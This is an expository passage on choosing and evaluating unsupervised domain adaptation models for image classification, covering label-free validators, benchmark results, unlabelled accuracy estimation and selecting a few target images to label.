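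Soft neighbourhood density (SND), which Saito and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures how tightly the target features cluster. For each target image, it converts the cosine similarities to all other target images into probabilities:

p(j) = exp(similarity to image j ÷ τ) ÷ sum of the same over all other images

The score is the average entropy of these probabilities, computed with a small temperature τ, such as 0.05. An image with 100 equally close neighbours and no others nearby has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.6. High scores are supposed to indicate good clusters, but a network that has stopped distinguishing classes can get the highest possible score. If it gives all 1,000 images in a set identical features, each image has 999 equally close neighbours and the score is ln 999, or 6.9.

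The table shows how much target accuracy was lost by using these validators to choose a model on one Office-Home transfer, from art to product pictures. The candidate models come from many methods and settings. The third column shows the loss when any model whose source accuracy is below 98% of the source-only model's is discarded first.

| Validator | All candidates | After discarding | Oracle |
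|---|---|---|---|
| IM | 57.5% | 68.2% | 73.8% |
| DEV | 1.5% | 61.0% | 73.6% |
| SND | 1.5% | 1.5% | 73.6% |

These accuracies are averages over the 65 classes, so a model that gives every picture the same label scores 1 ÷ 65, or 1.5%. DEV and SND apparently led to models that did this. The source-only model scored 69.1% on a separate set of product pictures, so on this transfer even the best label-free choice was probably no better than not adapting the model. Discarding models with low source accuracy usually helps, but on the transfer from photographs to clip art, it lowered IM's result from 55.0% to 49.5%.

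### Better validators, and where they fail

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested more validators on a million saved models from ten methods and 31 transfers. One of their new validators, ClassAMI, clusters the features without using the predicted classes, then measures how well the clusters match those classes. The averages below cover the 12 transfers of a 126-class version of DomainNet. For each method, the last column uses the validator that best ranked that method's models across the Office and DomainNet transfers.

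| Method | Source-only | Oracle selection | Best validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 50.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% (source accuracy) |
| MCC | 50.3% | 61.6% | 60.9% (ClassAMI) |

Choosing models by source accuracy preserves almost all of MCC's gain but none of DANN's. Adaptation with DANN slightly lowered source accuracy, so this criterion selects the unadapted model that DANN started from.

However, the researchers needed target labels to find out which validator suits MCC, so the result may not carry over to new data. MNIST to MNIST-M is a small test of this, since they left it out when matching validators to methods. On that task, MCC with ClassAMI scored 49.9%, almost eight points below the source-only model. ClassAMI also can't detect swapped classes. If a backbone gives night-time cars the features of daytime buses, the clusters and the predicted classes still match perfectly.

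*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 validators, using separate target images for adaptation, validation and testing. Over 21 transfers, a validator similar to ClassAMI selected MCC models with an average accuracy of 69.7%, against 63.5% for the source-only model and 72.4% for oracle selection. Choosing a saved model at random would have been risky, since only 15% of those from MCD beat the source-only model, and even the method with the highest share reached only 48%.

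Validators did worse when the source images were unavailable. On Office-Home, Ericsson and colleagues' candidates included the source-only model, which had 56.5% accuracy, so a good validator could always have chosen it. For AAD, a source-free method based on clustering, oracle selection gave 65.7% accuracy and the best validator gave 62.5%, but choosing by entropy gave 4.8%.

The results of test-time adaptation depended on the kind of shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the source-only model scored 70.6%, and all 12 applicable validators selected versions of Tent that scored between 76% and 84%. On Office-Home, the source-only model scored 57.0%, Tent with oracle selection reached only 57.2%, and the versions selected by the validators scored between 2.4% and 55.9%. Tent's success on corrupted images is therefore little reason to use it for a change of style.

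### Agreement between models

In a 2026 study of brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, Xiong and colleagues trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods and compared 13 validators on 11 transfers. Oracle selection averaged 84.5%, while the best validator for each transfer, which nobody could have known in advance, averaged 78.2%. Comparing models from different methods was especially hard. On one Alzheimer's transfer, low source loss had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among models from a single method, but −0.04 among the highest-scoring models from all methods.

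Part of the six-point gap may be due to chance, which no validator could reproduce. For each brain-scan transfer, oracle selection picks the most accurate of about 1,350 models on roughly 100 scans, then reports that model's accuracy on the same scans. An accuracy of 90% measured on 100 scans has a standard error of 3 points, so the best model's lead is probably partly due to chance.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, compare models with each other instead of relying on a single score:

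1. Use each validator to nominate one model from each adaptation method.
2. Average the nominated models' class probabilities for every target image, and take the top class as a reference label.
3. Select the model that agrees most with the reference labels, counting each class equally.

On seven transfers this gave 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for oracle selection. The approach assumes that the models make different mistakes. If most of them classify snowy cars as buses, the reference labels will be wrong too, and a model that classifies the cars correctly will get a lower score.

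Another option is to keep all the nominated models and average their predictions. On the five brain-scan transfers, this reached 87.6%, two points more than selecting one model by agreement. But on one X-ray transfer, averaging reached only 55.1%, while the model selected with the best validator reached 74.9%. *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that avoiding such worst cases should be a main aim of model selection.

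### Baselines, backbones and the amount of unlabelled data

Even with honest selection, two published results may differ for reasons unrelated to adaptation. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) ran the official code of several methods with everything except source training switched off. The resulting models should have had the same accuracy, but they differed considerably. One codebase used a deeper head, another averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, and a third altered the source images more strongly.

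They therefore rebuilt the methods in one framework and varied the backbone. From DomainNet photographs to clip art, a source-only ResNet-50 scored 44.9%, while a source-only Swin transformer of similar size scored 55.5%, a point more than the best published result for an adapted ResNet-50. Adaptation also helped less with better backbones. The best method increased accuracy relative to the source-only model by 20% with ResNet-50 but by only 7% with Swin. PMTrans, a recent method designed for transformers, did worse on this transfer than the much older CDAN when both used the same transformer.

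More unlabelled target data hardly helped either. With a quarter of the target images, most methods came within about a point of their accuracy with all of them, whereas doubling the labelled source data raised accuracy by up to 10 points. Accuracy can level off in this way without contradicting the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, although Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict because they take the theory to mean that target error falls as unlabelled data grows. The theory gives only an upper limit on target error, and extra unlabelled images shrink only the part of that limit that comes from sampling. The parts that come from the difference between the domains and from the joint error remain.

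UDA-Bench used each method's original settings at every data size because retuning them would have taken too many resources. Larger datasets might have needed different settings. The original settings may also have been chosen partly through oracle selection, which was common.

### Shifts that arise in practice

WILDS 2.0, by Sagawa and colleagues, tests whether methods that work on drawings and renderings also work in real applications. SwAV, which did best on the tumour slides, is a form of contrastive pretraining that groups images into clusters and trains the model to assign altered copies of the same image to the same cluster. All the models in the table used data augmentation.

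| Method | Tumour slides, new hospital | Satellite images, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% |
| Pseudo-labels, renewed every batch | 67.7% | 33.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% |
| Fully labelled | – | 58.7% |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV improved on the source-only model. Their results on tumour slides also varied less across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points for Noisy Student and 2.0 for SwAV, compared with 7.4 for the source-only model. No method beat the source-only model on wildlife camera photographs, where the unlabelled images came from different cameras than the target images.

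Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled images from a third group of domains, which for the tumour slides was a hospital in neither the source nor the target data. This procedure uses no target labels, and the VisDA challenge had used a similar one. But a user may not have labels from a third hospital, and the best settings for one hospital may not suit another.

Programming errors probably didn't cause the poor results, because the same implementations, apart from CORAL, beat the source-only model on DomainNet when transferring from photographs to sketches. For FixMatch, which did very well on DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues suspect that updating the pseudo-labels in every batch hurts, since Noisy Student updates them much less often. This doesn't explain why DANN lost almost 14 points on the tumour slides. Matching the domains may be less likely to mix up the classes on DomainNet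 because it shows everyday objects, for which ImageNet pretraining already provides useful features.

Later results on a different dataset support the same conclusion. Kalluri and colleagues transferred place classifiers from American to Asian photographs. The source-only model scored 34.6%, and four adaptation methods lowered this to 26.9–33.0%. Pretraining on pictures of places instead of ImageNet raised the source-only score to 42.0%, but all four methods lowered that too.

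### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

A validator only has to rank models, but deciding whether a model is good enough to use requires an estimate of its accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) divides existing estimates into those based on confidence, agreement between predictions, and changes in the distribution of predictions.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes two steps:

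1. On labelled source images held back from training, find the confidence threshold at which the share of images below it equals the error rate.
2. Use the share of target images above the threshold as the estimate of target accuracy.

If a model is wrong on 10% of source images and its confidence is below 70% on 10% of all source images, the threshold is 70%. If its confidence is above 70% on 72% of the target images, its estimated accuracy on them is 72%.

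ATC fails when the shift changes how confidence relates to correctness. For example, a classifier that confidently mistakes every snowy car for a bus gets a high accuracy estimate. Adaptation can cause the same problem, since methods such as entropy minimisation raise a model's confidence whether or not its predictions are correct. ATC is therefore likely to overrate some adapted models relative to the source-only model, and that comparison matters most here.

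Agreement on the line, also from 2022, uses several networks to estimate target accuracy. When their source and target accuracies follow a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree often follow the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Suppose the log odds of agreement fall by 1.1 from source to target, for example from 90% agreement to 75%. A network with 85% source accuracy should then have about 65% target accuracy.

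This estimate fails when target accuracy does not rise linearly with source accuracy. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, cite cases where the two are unrelated or negatively correlated. The estimate also fails when the networks make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers.

Newer methods use more information. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) use the raw class scores because converting them into probabilities discards their overall size. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* argues that most estimates rely entirely on the model being judged, and adds a large pretrained model as a second source of evidence. This only helps if the pretrained model is mostly right, and one of the smaller CLIP models is wrong on four out of five aircraft.

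The unlabelled data can be identical whether a classifier is always right or always wrong, as the earlier example of brightness scores at night showed. Any estimate based on them must then be the same in both cases, no matter how refined the method is.

### Labelling a few target images

A few labels can answer questions that unlabelled images cannot. On ten random pictures, the collapsed models in the transfer from art to product pictures would average about 0.15 correct answers, and the source-only model about seven, so ten labels are enough to reject the worst choices. Separating good models from slightly better ones takes more labels, because an accuracy of 80% measured on even 25 images has a standard error of 8 points.

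Xiong and colleagues tested this on their 11 medical transfers. They labelled 5 to 25 brain scans, or 1–5% of the validation images for the other transfers, and chose the model that was most accurate on the labelled images.

| How the model was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 brain scans, or 1% of other images | 74.8% |
| 15 brain scans, or 3% | 78.0% |
| 25 brain scans, or 5% | 79.5% |
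| Best validator for each transfer | 78.2% |
| Oracle selection | 84.5% |

Using the smallest number of labels gives worse results than using the best validator, and using the largest number gives slightly better ones. Both sets of results are optimistic, because nobody could know beforehand which validator would be best, and the labelled images were also included in the final test, where 25 scans made up about a quarter of the total.

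Choosing which images to label makes the labels go further. If two models disagree on a tenth of the images, 100 random labels include only about ten that favour one model over the other. Kay and colleagues developed CODA, which concentrates on informative images:

1. Combine all the models' predictions into consensus labels, and use these for a first estimate of how often each model confuses each pair of classes.
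2. Compute the probability that each model is the best.
3. Ask a person to label the image that should reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most.
4. Update the estimates and repeat.

CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best on more than half of 26 image and text tasks, and fewer than 100 on more than 80% of them. It does not choose its examples at random, so a model's accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy on the target. Estimating the selected model's error rate still requires a labeled random sample from the target.

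Labels can also be used for training, which Musgrave and colleagues consider the better use. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) observes that few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on some labelled images, and proposes labelling slightly more than the check requires and training on the extra images. In *Combating Label Distribution Shift for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022), a method that selects which target images to label was tested on two DomainNet transfers. With 2% of the images labelled, it often matched or beat earlier methods that used 10%. But with only 25 labels for 65 classes, most classes would have no labelled target image, so the labels are probably better used to check the model.

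The time needed to label target images should be weighed against the time needed to adapt without labels. Labelling a brain scan takes an expert's time, but Xiong and colleagues needed 6 to 15 hours on a GPU to train one adaptation method with one setting on the brain scans. At that rate, training nine methods with three settings each would take about 160 to 400 hours, and choosing among the results would take more time.
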